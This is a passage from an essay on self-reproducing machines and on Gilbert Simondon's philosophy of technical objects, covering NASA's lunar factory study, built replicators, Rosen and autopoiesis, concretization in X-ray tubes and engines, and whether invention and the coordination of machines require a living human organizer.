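Von Neumann's machine also depends on a supply of ready-made parts. He knew he had set aside the question of how the parts are made, and thought it might be the more important half of the problem. Material closure, or closure of matter, is the share of materials and parts that a self-reproducing machine can supply for itself.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents designs from a 1980 NASA summer study for a lunar factory that would mine the soil, extract the elements, make parts from them and assemble the parts into more factory equipment. One version would grow from a 100-ton "seed". Besides closure of matter, the team considered closure of energy, which means that the factory generates all the power it needs, and closure of information, which means that it controls all the work itself. A fully closed factory would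 still take in soil and sunlight, so it would not be a perpetual motion machine.

To estimate closure of matter, the team worked out how much soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. For an element n the amount is

Rₙ = Oₙ / (EₙIₙ),

where Oₙ is the element's share of the product, Iₙ its share of the soil and Eₙ the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which the team took to be 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil in the lunar plains, so a machine that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram for its iron. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million. If just a thousandth of the machine were copper, the factory would have to process about 75 kilograms.

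Rare elements therefore dominate the cost of full closure. The team compared three possible compositions for the factory:

| Composition | Elements | Soil per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own estimate for the factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| A simplified mix based on American consumption | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| A fuller mix based on American consumption | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for more than 90 per cent closure. The team suggested that it might be more economical to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts". Earlier studies of space manufacturing, which did not involve self-replication, had put attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent. The missing items included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

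These percentages make the factory look more independent than it would be. They measure mass, and chips weigh very little, so a factory could make 96 per cent of itself and still depend on Earth for everything that controls it. The table also counts elements rather than parts. Lunar soil is about a fifth silicon, but the factory would still need equipment to turn silicon into chips, and equipment to make that equipment. *Are self replicating machines feasible* likewise requires a fully closed factory to produce its tools as well as its parts.

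According to the team, this chain ends only if making each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind. If a factory has 1,000 kinds of part and each requires an average of half a new kind, the total is 1,000 + 500 + 250 + …, or 2,000. As evidence that the chain does end, the team pointed to the industrial economy, whose machines make all its machines. But that economy also has human workers, so it demonstrates closure of matter but not of information. The team admitted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

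Even a small shortfall limits growth. *Feasibility*, the engineering part of the report, estimates that the factory could produce about a million tons a year after ten working years. According to the team's table, that would take twenty calendar years and require all the units to help build each new one. If 5 per cent of those million tons had to come from Earth, people would have to ship 50,000 tons a year to the Moon, and the factory would multiply only as fast as they sent the parts.

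People on Earth would also do the design work. The team wrote that later factories need not be exact copies, because people could improve them by remote design and control.

### Replicators that people have built

Nobody has built the lunar factory. The NASA team proposed developing it in stages. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts. The copy would then have to do the same, which the team called a fertility test. Next, the robot would assemble other useful products, then make its own parts from bars and sheets of metal, and finally start from raw minerals.

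Simple replicators already existed. In the 1950s the British geneticist Lionel Penrose made wooden blocks with hooks. When he shook a tray of loose blocks, they stayed loose, but if he added a pair that was already hooked together, other blocks hooked up in the same way. The chemist Homer Jacobson did something similar with a model railway, on which a pair of carriages steered passing carriages into a siding to form a second pair. Both men supplied the parts and the energy that moved them, and Jacobson also supplied the track. The NASA team used the example of a robot that could "reproduce" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot to show how well-chosen parts can make the problem trivial.

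In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a four-cube robot that assembled a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. Each cube contained a motor and a processor. People made the cubes and placed them within the robot's reach, so the robot was at the first of NASA's stages.

Unlike the Cornell robot, which assembles parts it cannot make, the RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, makes parts but cannot assemble them. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the project in 2005, and in *John von Neumann and the Universal Constructor* (2006) he described von Neumann's constructor as "a self-copying manufacturing machine". Early RepRaps could print roughly half of their own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. People bought the motors, electronics, metal rods and plastic, and assembled the new printer by hand. Users also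 made the changes that have greatly improved the RepRap's design.

Experiments with living cells have gone further. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Josh Bongard and colleagues described clusters of frog cells that swam around a dish and pushed loose cells into piles, some of which grew into new swimming clusters. The process soon died out, but a computer program that generated and judged candidate shapes found a C-shaped cluster that kept it going for more generations. The researchers supplied the loose cells, which could already stick together and grow the hairs they swim with, so we can learn little from the experiment about what metal machines can do.

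Lipson's group, by then at Columbia University, turned from reproduction to growth. In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues described robots made of bars that can lengthen, shorten and join magnetically at their ends. The bars formed larger structures, and one pyramid-shaped robot added another bar, which it used like a walking stick to move downhill faster. These robots can also shed a failed bar and replace it. This is a limited form of the self-repair that Kant's watch lacked, but people manufacture every bar, including its battery and motor.

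### Whether only organisms produce themselves

The machines in these experiments fall far short of organisms, but that does not show that all machines must. Three later accounts of life gave reasons for distinguishing organisms from machines.

The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem argued in "Machine and Organism", an essay that began as a lecture in 1946–47, that organisms construct, maintain, regulate and repair themselves, whereas a machine needs a mechanic to build and maintain it. He also thought that organisms are less tied to fixed functions. If the part of a small child's brain that normally handles speech is damaged, other parts can often take over, but one part of a machine usually cannot do the work of another.

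Much of this describes only the machines of the 1940s, and not all of those, since Ashby's homeostat could compensate for a cut wire. Canguilhem's deeper claim was that we cannot explain organisms by comparing them to machines, because machines exist only as products of living beings. He saw technology as an extension of life, much as the rival author in *Erewhon* did. This is a good reason not to explain the organism by treating the machine as something simpler. It is a weaker argument about what machines can do, because people would have built the first lunar factory but not its hundredth generation.

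Robert Rosen, an American theoretical biologist, argued that machines cannot, even in principle, make and repair themselves as organisms do. A cell's enzymes (f) turn food into the cell's materials. The enzymes break down, so something else (Φ) has to rebuild them. Φ also breaks down, which seems to require a third thing to rebuild it, and so on. According to Rosen, an organism ends this series with a loop, in which the materials that f produces help to rebuild Φ. He called this "closure to efficient causation", meaning that everything that does the making is itself made inside the system. He argued that no machine can have this closure because an algorithm can compute everything a machine does but cannot compute a loop in which each item presupposes the others.

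Rosen had raised a similar difficulty against von Neumann in 1959. If we define a machine partly by what it can produce, and its products include the machine itself, then we seem to need the machine before we can define it. But von Neumann's constructor turns descriptions into machines, and we can define it without mentioning that one of the descriptions is its own. Loops of production in a factory also take time, so no machine has to exist before itself. A lathe can cut a gear today that replaces a worn gear in another lathe tomorrow, and the second lathe can later cut a gear for the first.

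Rosen's defenders would reply that a factory's parts have separate functions, which an engineer can specify one at a time, and that an organism's parts do not. That may be true, but the loop alone does not establish it. In 2006 Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued that Rosen's central proof is invalid, and Rosen's former student A. H. Louie defended it. If the proof worked, it would rule out a fully closed factory, however good its engineers were, but it is too doubtful to support that conclusion.

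The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela agreed that organisms produce themselves but did not conclude that machines can't. In the early 1970s they introduced the term autopoiesis, which means self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and it meets two conditions:

- The components, through their interactions, keep regenerating the network that produced them.
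- They also mark the system off as a distinct unit in space, as a cell's membrane does.

A car factory fails the test because it produces cars, while other firms produce its robots. Maturana and Varela called such systems allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves. Von Neumann's constructor, at least as he described it, also fails because it produces another constructor but does not renew its own parts. Maturana and Varela regarded reproduction as secondary, because a thing has to exist as a unit before it can reproduce, and by their definition a mule is alive even though it usually cannot reproduce.

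Maturana and Varela called organisms autopoietic machines, and they rejected the idea that people could never make one. No existing machine of metal and plastic meets their definition, but the definition does not rule one out. A lunar factory that replaced all its worn parts, including its outer walls, would come close to meeting it. Unlike Kant's watch, it could replace its own parts for a thousand years. But if each new part were identical to the old one, the factory would still have the design that people sent to the Moon.

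## Simondon on invention and the evolution of technical objects

Gilbert Simondon wanted to explain why real machines, unlike a lunar factory that only copies its own parts, change their design over time. He had studied under Canguilhem. According to Monoskop's *Gilbert Simondon*, he wrote his book on machines between 1954 and 1958 as the second of his two doctoral theses.

In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, Simondon (1958) argues that technical objects evolve by a logic of their own, which neither their makers nor their buyers decide. He also argues that they evolve only if somebody invents. Technical evolution, he wrote, may be necessary, but "it is not automatic". The two claims are compatible because they concern different parts of the process. The conflicts inside a machine determine what has to change and rule out most ways of changing it, but somebody still has to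 find a way that works.

### Concretization

Simondon thought it was a mistake to classify machines by their use, and preferred to group them by descent. A steam engine and a clockwork spring are both engines, but the spring works much more like a crossbow than like a steam engine. He judged how far a machine had evolved by how its parts work together rather than by how useful it was. A car engine of 1910 was better than one of 1956 for some purposes, since it could run very hot without seizing and its ignition needed no battery. Old engines from scrapped cars still ran reliably in fishing boats. Simondon nevertheless considered the 1956 engine more evolved because its parts depended more closely on one another.

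Simondon called the evolution of technical objects concretization, a process in which an object's parts come to serve several functions that support one another. In an early, "abstract" object, each part has one job, and the engineer adds more parts to stop the first ones from interfering with each other. Simondon compared the parts of an old engine to people who work together, each in turn, without knowing one another.

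His simplest example is the cylinder head of an air-cooled engine. In the first engines, the fins on the outside of the head served only to cool it. In later engines, they also act as ribs that stop the head from bending under gas pressure. A ribbed head can therefore be thinner than a smooth one, which improves cooling. The two functions still conflict somewhat, because the fins stiffen the head most in a slightly different position from the one where they catch the most air.

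Simondon gave a mainly technical reason for expecting machines to develop in this direction. Abstract machines use more material and break down more easily. If the pump of a water-cooled engine fails, the engine soon overheats, whereas an air-cooled engine always gives off heat. He also thought that machines settle into a few stable types because their functions can converge in only a few ways, even though people's wants vary without limit. Buyers' demands mostly hinder this process. A custom-made car has the same engine and chassis as any other, plus accessories that make it heavier and raise its centre of gravity. Butler had thought that a design's survival depended on human use, but Simondon thought it depended more on whether the machine's own parts work well together.

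The later history of engine cooling fits Simondon's theory poorly. By his standard, an air-cooled engine is more concrete than one with a water pump, yet Volkswagen began to move to water cooling in the 1970s, and Porsche switched its 911 in the 1990s. They did so partly because water keeps an engine at a more even temperature, which makes it easier to run cleanly. Simondon did warn that fashion and advertising distort car design, and that aviation is a better place to look for technical progress. But the more even temperature was a technical reason for the change. If every case that fits the theory is attributed to the logic of the machine, and every case that doesn't is attributed to customers, no evidence can count against it. Stengers (2002), in *Comment hériter de Simondon*, complains more generally of a "Simondonian magic" that discourages readers from testing his claims.

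Simondon's photographs have a similar weakness as evidence. One series, reproduced with his commentary in Schmidgen's *Machine Cinematography* (2012), shows radio tubes from 1924 to 1952. Simondon points out that the ebonite socket shrinks and disappears while the working parts come to fill the whole glass. The trend in these tubes is real, but he chose them already knowing how the series ended. Adding a transistor, which has no glass and no vacuum, would have made the series look much less continuous.

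### From the Crookes tube to the Coolidge tube

The best example in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* is the X-ray tube, because there the conflict between functions is easy to identify and so is its removal. An X-ray tube drives electrons into a piece of metal. In the Crookes tube, the type in use when Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, the electrons come from a small amount of gas. Simondon describes its working roughly like this:

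1. A high voltage between a negative electrode (the cathode) and a positive one (the anode) breaks up gas molecules and sets electrons free.
2. The same voltage accelerates the electrons.
3. The electrons hit a metal target called the anticathode, which gives off a little of their energy as X-rays.

The gas supplies the electrons in the first step and obstructs them in the second, because they run into gas molecules on their way to the target. Pumping out some of the gas clears the path but leaves fewer electrons. The gas also sticks to the electrodes as the tube ages, so makers had to fit valves to let more gas in. And because the electrons do not come from a precise spot, nobody could focus them well.

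William Coolidge of General Electric got rid of this conflict in 1913. He pumped out practically all the gas and put a filament in the cathode. The filament gives off electrons when it is hot enough, so the voltage only has to accelerate them. The cathode became a small bowl around the filament, and its shape directs the electrons in a narrow beam onto a few square millimetres of the target.

Coolidge's cathode took over one job from the gas, and his anode combined several. In the Crookes tube the anode could sit almost anywhere and the target was a separate piece. In the Coolidge tube a single bar of solid copper serves as both, cut at an angle with a tungsten plate set into the cut. The bar attracts the electrons, stops them and carries the heat to cooling fins outside the glass. There is a lot of heat to remove because only about 1 per cent of the electrons' energy becomes X-rays. These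 functions support one another. Copper conducts both electricity and heat well, and the anode is the best place for the target because the electrons reach their highest speed only after crossing the whole voltage.

Simondon uses "concretization" both for separating functions, as with the production and acceleration of electrons, and for combining them, as in the anode. His test for progress is whether a conflict disappears or a side effect becomes useful. Without that test, almost any change might count. The Coolidge tube passes because removing the gas ended the conflict over it.

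The example also shows why he thought machines develop in leaps. If an engineer pumps out the gas but leaves the cathode cold, there are hardly any electrons. If she adds a hot filament but leaves the gas in, it still gets in the way. Because neither change helps on its own, an engineer who made one change at a time and dropped every change that didn't help would probably never arrive at Coolidge's tube.

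This doesn't show that only a mind can make the leap. If a tube has 40 features and each could change in one way, there are 40 single changes and 780 pairs of changes, and trying all the pairs is laborious but possible. Getting "heat the cathode" onto the list of possible changes is harder. Simondon says that nobody could have conceived of the Coolidge tube before the discovery that hot metal emits electrons. He also says that the Crookes tube already contained the potential for the Coolidge tube. Both can be true if the problem arose in the old tube and the answer came from research on something else, but then the X-ray tube did not evolve entirely by its own logic.

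### Minor and major improvements

The Coolidge tube also has a conflict between sharp pictures and short exposures. A sharp picture requires X-rays from a very small spot on the tungsten, and a short exposure requires a powerful electron beam. But a powerful beam on a small spot melts the tungsten, because nearly all the beam's energy turns into heat.

Engineers reduced this problem with the rotating anode, a disc-shaped target spun by a magnetic field from outside the glass. The beam strikes the same place in the tube, so the X-rays still come from a fixed point, but the metal there keeps changing. If the beam covers a spot 2 millimetres square, 40 millimetres from the centre of the disc, then without rotation 4 square millimetres of metal take all the heat. Spinning the disc spreads the heat over a ring about 251 millimetres long and 2 wide, which has more than 100 times the area.

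Simondon called the spinning disc a minor improvement. A minor improvement leaves the distribution of functions as it was and only reduces the harm from a conflict between them. A major improvement redistributes the functions so that the conflict goes away, as Coolidge did when he removed the gas. The spinning disc wastes the same share of energy as the fixed one. It also makes the tube less concrete, since the beam will melt the disc almost instantly if the disc stops. The maker therefore adds a relay that cuts off the high voltage unless current is flowing to the motor. But the relay can fail to protect the disc, because current may still flow when the disc sticks on a worn axle.

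This distinction is useful because it separates adjusting a design from reorganizing it. Samuel's checkers program, for example, adjusted the weights of its terms but could not reorganize its own method of learning, and Samuel had to do that himself. The distinction is unrelated to practical importance, since Simondon admitted that a minor improvement can matter a great deal.

Simondon also claimed that minor improvements obstruct major ones. He argued that they hide a machine's real faults and let manufacturers present a series of small changes as continuous progress. The rotating anode is a poor example of this. Simondon thought the major improvement to the X-ray tube would be to turn far more of the electrons' energy into X-rays, so that a few hundred watts would do the work of several kilowatts, and he described the rotating anode as a provisional substitute for it. But by a rule of thumb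 in physics, the share of energy that becomes X-rays is about 10⁻⁹ × Z × V, where Z is the atomic number of the target and V the voltage. For tungsten (Z = 74) at 100,000 volts, this is 0.74 per cent. Rearranging the tube can't raise that share much, as long as the tube works by stopping electrons in solid metal. Hospitals still use rotating anodes more than sixty years after Simondon wrote, and it seems unlikely that these have kept people from finding a better tube all this time. Inventors often can't tell in advance whether a conflict can be removed or follows from the laws of physics.

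### How a lineage begins

A machine's functions can be redistributed only once the machine exists. According to Simondon, each lineage of machines starts with a "synthetic act of invention", which combines things that nobody had combined before into a new way of working. Later machines in the lineage keep and develop this way of working, which he called the lineage's technical essence.

One of Simondon's examples is the diode, the ancestor of the radio tubes in his photographs. Physicists had long known that electric charges can cross a tube of thin gas, and the current could flow in either direction. In a diode, one electrode is hot and the other cold. Only the hot one emits electrons, so current can pass in only one direction. The invention combined the crossing of charges with this asymmetry between the electrodes.

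His other main example is the gas engine. Its cylinder, piston and valves resemble those of a steam engine, but the fuel burns inside the cylinder, so the cylinder also serves as boiler and furnace. Rudolf Diesel's engine belongs to the same lineage and shows how an essence develops. In a petrol engine, compression heats the mixture of fuel and air and may make it detonate too violently, which limits how far the engine can compress it. A diesel engine compresses air alone and injects the fuel when the air is hottest, using the heat of compression to ignite the fuel instead of having to limit it.

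Simondon sometimes called such beginnings absolute, but he was more careful when he discussed specific cases. He said the diode was not entirely an absolute origin, because so much of it was already known. The number of lineages also depends on how finely we describe machines. For example, the steam engine and the diesel belong to one lineage if we classify engines by their pistons, but to two if we classify them by where the fuel burns.

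The history of the diode also makes "act" slightly misleading. Thomas Edison noticed in the 1880s that a current would flow from the hot filament of a light bulb to a separate piece of metal, but he did little with it. John Ambrose Fleming used the effect to make a detector of radio waves in 1904. The synthesis, if it was a single act, was spread over two people and twenty years. Even if every lineage does begin with an act of invention, that doesn't establish what sort of thing can perform one.

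### The argument from the associated milieu

Simondon took up that question in the second chapter of his book. In *Invention and Imagination in the Work of Gilbert Simondon*, Barthélémy (2025) translates and explains the main passages. Simondon's argument starts from the Guimbal turbine, a hydroelectric machine whose generator sits inside the pipe that carries the water.

Earlier generators were too big to fit in the pipe, and a much smaller one would have burned out in air because its small surface could not have shed enough heat. In the Guimbal turbine, the generator sits in the water inside a sealed casing filled with oil. The oil insulates the windings and carries their heat to the casing, and the water outside takes it away. The generator has to be small to fit in the pipe, and the cooling it gets there allows it to be that small. The river existed before the turbine, but this cooling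 system did not. Simondon called the churning oil and water the machine's associated milieu, meaning surroundings that a technical object helps to create and needs in order to work.

The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Some technical objects work only in an associated milieu that doesn't exist until they do.
2. Nobody can build up such an object piece by piece, because it is viable as a whole or not at all.
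3. So the inventor has to arrange the parts according to how they will affect one another once the object is running. Simondon described this as "the present being conditioned by the future".
4. This takes foresight and imagination. In the inventor's mind, ideas of the parts must act on one another as the parts themselves will.
5. Living beings can do this because they also maintain the conditions on which they depend. They carry their associated milieu with them.
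6. So the invention of such objects requires a living, thinking being.

The first premise is true of the Guimbal turbine and many other machines. The other premises are less secure, and a simple model of the turbine helps show why.

Suppose the windings of a generator give off 10 kilowatts of heat when they are no warmer than their surroundings. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4 per cent per degree, so the heat rises at that rate too. If the oil and water carry off 0.2 kilowatts for every degree by which the windings are warmer, the windings will settle at the temperature difference T where the two amounts are equal:

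10(1 + 0.004T) = 0.2T.

This gives T = 62.5 degrees. Now suppose the same generator runs in air, which carries off only 0.03 kilowatts per degree. Each degree of warming then adds 0.04 kilowatts of heat, more than the air removes, so the windings keep getting hotter until they burn out. As Simondon says, this generator is viable only together with its milieu.

But that is true only of the generator at full power. Halving the current cuts the heat to a quarter, or 2.5 kilowatts, and in air the windings then settle at 125 degrees above their surroundings, which good insulation can withstand. An engineer could therefore start with a low-power generator in air, improve the cooling in stages and raise the power each time. The example doesn't establish whether anyone did this, only that an object can depend on its milieu to a greater or lesser degree. When it does, "as a whole or not at all" is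 too strong.

Organisms are a larger problem for the second premise. A cell's enzymes work only in the fluid enclosed by its membrane, and the cell needs those enzymes to make the membrane. This is a very good example of an associated milieu, yet biologists explain such arrangements by natural selection, which involves no foresight. Simondon could answer that living things are concrete from the start, as he says in another context. That is plausible for each organism, since it begins as part of another, but it doesn't explain how the first organisms arose.

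Simondon himself seems to have had some doubts that concretization always requires a goal. In the 1980 English translation of *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, the first chapter ends by stating without qualification that physical causes alone could not produce concretization without a goal that living beings have thought out. The 2017 translation includes a correction intended for the 1958 manuscript, which limits the claim to "in the majority of cases" and mentions oscillators and amplifiers that occur in nature, and perhaps the origin of life. If physical causes can sometimes produce concretization without a goal, the argument needs a reason why they couldn't do so in a machine.

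### Whether a simulator could anticipate the milieu

According to the third and fourth premises, an inventor has to work with a whole that doesn't exist yet. A computer can do this with the equation above. It starts by assuming no warming, which gives 10 kilowatts of heat and a temperature difference of 50 degrees. At that difference the windings give off 12 kilowatts, which raises it to 60 degrees. The next results are 62 and 62.4 degrees, and further repetitions approach 62.5. A program could repeat the calculation for thousands of combinations of size, oil and casing and keep the best. Programs that search for designs with simulators already do this kind of work.

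The program can take account of a milieu that does not yet exist. A present description of the future machine guides the search, so nothing in the future acts on the present here either. The same must be true of Guimbal, who had only his idea of the turbine to work from. The simulation also seems to do what the fourth premise requires, since its temperatures and flows act on one another as those in the machine will.

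Barthélémy would not accept this comparison. He stresses that by "analogy" Simondon means that two things have the same relations among their parts, not that they look alike. On his reading, the analogy holds between the machine and the schemes that the brain conceives, not between the machine and the brain itself. The brain is more than any of its schemes, which is why it can invent many different machines. But a computer is also more than the simulation it is running, since the same computer can calculate the temperature of a turbine and later the path of electrons in an X-ray tube. So if some difference between brains and computers matters here, it must be another one.

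A better objection is that a simulator contains only the physics that someone has put into it or it has learned from data. A simulator whose equations left out the emission of electrons by hot metal would never have found the Coolidge tube, however long it ran. Simondon insisted that science never gives an engineer complete knowledge of what will happen inside a machine, and that its parts have effects nobody intended.

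Human inventors have the same limitation, as one of Simondon's examples shows. The triode is a radio tube in which a wire grid controls the flow of electrons from the cathode to the anode. The grid and the anode affected each other electrically, which could make the tube oscillate, so engineers put a screen between them as a shield. Because the screen lay in the path of the electrons, it needed a positive voltage to let them through. This voltage also accelerated the electrons, and the tube's amplification rose from a few dozen times to about 200. Simondon wrote that nobody had obtained this combination of functions intentionally.

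The new tube, the tetrode, had a new fault, because electrons knocked out of the anode flew back to the screen. The Dutch engineer Bernard Tellegen stopped them with a third grid. Other tubes achieved much the same effect by aligning the wires of the screen with those of the control grid, which Simondon considered the more concrete solution because it needed no additional part.

The engineers anticipated some things about the tube and found out the rest after building it, which does not fit well with the idea that an inventor first anticipates the whole. Simondon similarly says that people built evolved machines in general before fully planning them, and discovered by experience that their parts were compatible. A program connected to a workshop or a laboratory could in principle learn from experience too. So incomplete foresight does limit simulators, but it is no reason to reserve invention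 for living beings.

### Whether the argument shows who can invent

Even if every earlier step were sound, the fifth premise would explain only why living beings *can* invent. In the passage that Barthélémy translates, Simondon says that the living being can invent because it carries its associated milieu with it. Birds can fly because they have wings that flap, but this doesn't show that aeroplanes can't fly. Similarly, to conclude that only living beings can invent, we would also have to know that there is no other way to acquire the ability.

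The explanation is also doubtful as it stands. Bacteria and plants maintain the conditions on which they depend, but they don't invent machines. The turbine also helps to maintain the conditions on which it depends, though it can't carry its environment, the river, with it. So maintaining oneself is not enough for invention. A person can also think about something without resembling it, as a meteorologist does when working out how a storm will sustain itself. Plants lack thought, and if thought is what makes invention possible, then life matters only if thought requires it, which the argument doesn't show.

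*Affectivité et invention chez Gilbert Simondon* (Bruschi, 2011) gives life a more convincing role. On Bruschi's reading, feeling reveals a problem between a living being and its surroundings, and the being solves the problem by inventing. A cold person, for example, has a reason to invent a stove. This resembles Jonas's view that things matter only to a being with needs, and it may be right that a simulator has no problems of its own. But the argument concerns where the goal of an invention comes from. An inventor can start from someone else's problem, as engineers do when they work for clients, so the argument leaves open whether a machine could find the solution.

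Simondon resists separating human beings from other living things, as Barthélémy (2012) stresses in *Glossary Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon*. In a passage reprinted in Crevoisier and Widmaier's *Dossier Simondon* (2023), Simondon describes man as both an inventor and a living being who can solve problems of compatibility between machines. This is the basis of his view that people should organize machines, so an outdated idea of life would be a serious problem for him. Barthélémy, in *Life and Technology*, finds that Simondon's sources on living beings are hard to reconcile with present science.

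### How closely machines resemble organisms

Simondon accused cybernetics of starting from the false assumption that living beings and self-regulating machines are identical. He thought one could say at most that machines tend towards being concrete. But he also held that a machine comes to resemble a natural object as it evolves. By "artificial" he meant that people have to keep intervening to preserve a thing, regardless of who made it. A greenhouse flower bred for its petals has become more artificial, because it sets no seed and has lost its resistance to cold and drought. A machine becomes less artificial when it no longer needs the laboratory in which its inventor first got it to work.

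Simondon's readers disagree about how far the comparison goes. Lamy-Rested (2023) reads him as blurring the line between the organic and the inorganic, towards a "technical life". Voss (2024), in *Gilbert Simondon and Different Senses of "Evolution"*, finds a "quasi-biological" scheme in his account of machines, but not in his main thesis, where he modelled everything that forms and develops on physical processes. She thinks he spoke of technical evolution to give technical objects a certain autonomy and dignity. *Simondon écologiste ?* (2022) borrows a more cautious phrase from Barthélémy, "triple asymptotic analogy". On this view, machines become more like natural objects without ever becoming them, as a curve approaches its asymptote without reaching it.

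Simondon's writings better support the cautious reading. He warned against drawing conclusions from outward resemblances between machines and living things. In a 1961 essay, published in English as *Technical Mentality* (Simondon, 2009), he added that technical activity does not produce an indivisible organism. A mechanic can take a machine apart, replace one piece and reassemble it, and a good designer plans for this from the beginning. Lamy-Rested's reading is easier to defend as an account of where Simondon's ideas lead than of what he believed.

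Neither reading helps the argument about invention much. If machines could become as concrete as organisms, nothing in the argument would prevent them from inventing. If they can only approach that concreteness, Simondon has to say what they will always lack and why invention requires it. His answer to the first question is that no machine is ever completely concrete, because its designers never fully understand the physical effects inside it. That may well make a machine less reliable than an organism, but it is hard to see why it should stop the machine from inventing.

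## Automatic machines, open machines and the people who run them

Simondon's argument about invention concerned machines that do not exist yet, but he also thought that people have a permanent job among existing machines. In the introduction to *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, he argues that advanced machines need someone to organize them, although people often judge a machine by how long they can leave it alone.

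### Automatism and the margin of indetermination

A machine is automatic when it runs through a fixed sequence without outside intervention. A musical box is a nearly pure case, because once wound it plays its tune whatever happens in the room. Simondon called automatism "a fairly low degree of technical perfection" and complained that people who worship machines treat it as the measure of perfection. He argued that builders have to give up many of a machine's possible uses to make it automatic. He thought that industry automates more for economic and social reasons than for technical ones.

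His own measure was the margin of indetermination, the part of a machine's working left open, so that it can respond to information from outside. Shannon's mathematics shows why a machine needs such a margin. If S is the signal that reaches the machine and A is what the machine does, then

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S) ≤ H(A).

The musical box has only one tune, so H(A) is zero and no signal can change what it plays. A machine with eight possible actions can respond to at most 3 bits of information. But a margin of indetermination does not guarantee that a machine responds to signals, since a box that picked one of eight tunes at random would have such a margin and still respond to none.

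Simondon's example of an open machine was the computer. Its circuits allow many connections, and a program narrows that range to suit one job, so the same machine can extract cube roots or translate a simple text.

The computer also weakens Simondon's claim that automatism makes machines less versatile. This is true of a musical box, which needs a new cylinder for each new tune. But a washing machine with a chip offers more programmes than one with a clockwork timer, and it needs no more attention. "Automatic" can mean that a machine follows a fixed sequence or that it runs without people. Simondon's criticism applies to the first sense, but a machine can run without people and still be very open to information.

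### The conductor

The two meanings matter for Simondon's next claim, that a group of open machines needs a person as its permanent organizer and interpreter. He compared this person to the conductor of an orchestra. A conductor sets the tempo but also adjusts it to what he hears, and the players influence one another through him. He works among them, unlike the overseer of a gang of slaves. Simondon's reasoning seems to be this:

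1. An advanced machine has a margin of indetermination, so it can take in information.
2. Several such machines can work together only if each receives suitable information from the others.
3. Someone must interpret the machines to one another and adjust their margins.
4. Only a living being can do this.
5. So a group of open machines needs a person.

In the first two steps, the information need not come from a person. An acoustic torpedo gets its information from a ship's propellers. Simondon knew that machines can also inform each other directly, and mentioned an oscillator that keeps another in time by sending it pulses. He said that even then a person regulates the margin of indetermination.

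A simple oscillator shows what he may have had in mind. Suppose it builds up a charge and fires every 20 milliseconds. A pulse can make it fire early, but only in the last millisecond, when the charge is almost high enough. If pulses arrive every 19.5 milliseconds, the oscillator fires in time with them. If they arrive every 18 milliseconds, they miss the sensitive period and the oscillator still fires every 20. With a sensitive period of ten milliseconds, it would follow the faster pulses, but stray interference would also set it off more often.

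Neither oscillator sets the length of this period, so Simondon is right that something else must, but it can be another circuit. Some radio receivers respond to a wide range of frequencies while they search for a signal and automatically narrow the range once they find it. An engineer decided in advance what counts as a good signal, but nobody has to stand by as permanent organizer. The comparison with an orchestra also supports Simondon less than it seems to, since the Orpheus Chamber Orchestra in New York has played without a conductor since 1972.

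Butler's locomotives needed drivers to keep them out of one another's way. Airliners now carry units that exchange radio messages when two aircraft come too close, and work out which should climb and which should descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, the units instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who could not see these instructions, told the first crew to descend. The crew obeyed him, both aircraft descended, and 71 people died in the collision. In the seconds before it, the units coordinated the aircraft better than the controller did. People reorganized the system over the following months, and aviation authorities clarified that pilots should follow the unit when it conflicts with the controller.

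### Simondon's reasons for requiring a living organizer

In Part Two of his book, Simondon defends the fourth step. According to *The Secret Life of Machines* (2023), a reader's commentary on that part, one of his reasons is that a machine stores whatever it records, whereas a person's memories affect how she perceives what comes next. Simondon wrote that "the living is that in which the a posteriori becomes a priori". For example, a doctor who has studied thousands of X-rays sees a fracture where her patient sees grey smudges.

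This was a fair contrast between a person and magnetic tape. But in 1958, the year Simondon's book came out, the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a simple neural network. Each correction changed the strengths of its connections and therefore how it classified later examples. What it had learned became part of how it received new information, which Simondon thought was possible only for living things.

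Another reason concerns information itself, which he placed between pure chance and complete regularity. A signal is informative only to something that has an expectation about it. According to *The Secret Life of Machines*, this means that one machine's operation can inform another only if people have some notion of what the first machine should do. A monitor could, however, learn a pump's normal vibration from a month of recordings and shut a valve when the vibration changed. But if the pump became much quieter, the monitor could not determine from the recordings alone whether someone had repaired the pump or it was about to fail. To judge whether the change was good or bad, it would also need a goal for the pump.

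The case for a human organizer therefore depends on goals. Simondon discusses them most fully in notes to his main thesis, which Alombert (2024) reprints in *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon*. A self-regulating machine reduces the gap between its result and its goal. It may also use earlier results to adjust the mechanism that does this, but he argues that this only fits the machine more closely to its surroundings and shrinks its margin of indetermination. A person can come across information that makes her question the goal, and she may then change her ends, which Simondon calls conversion. He concludes that machines have questions to answer but no problems, because a problem, in his sense, includes the person who has it. For example, a chess player has to find good moves, as a chess program does, but she can also wonder whether to give up chess and study medicine.

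This describes Samuel's checkers program well, since it could not have decided to stop trying to win. It is less convincing for every possible machine. Language models learn from a huge range of text and can then do many tasks without being trained for each one, so a machine that adapts does not always narrow what it can do. Simondon also says that a machine's basic rules stay fixed during an operation, whereas a person's can change. But by Ashby's later argument about self-organization, a person whose brain obeys fixed laws also has a single unchanging rule. Simondon needs to explain why a person's change of ends is more than a complicated result of that rule.

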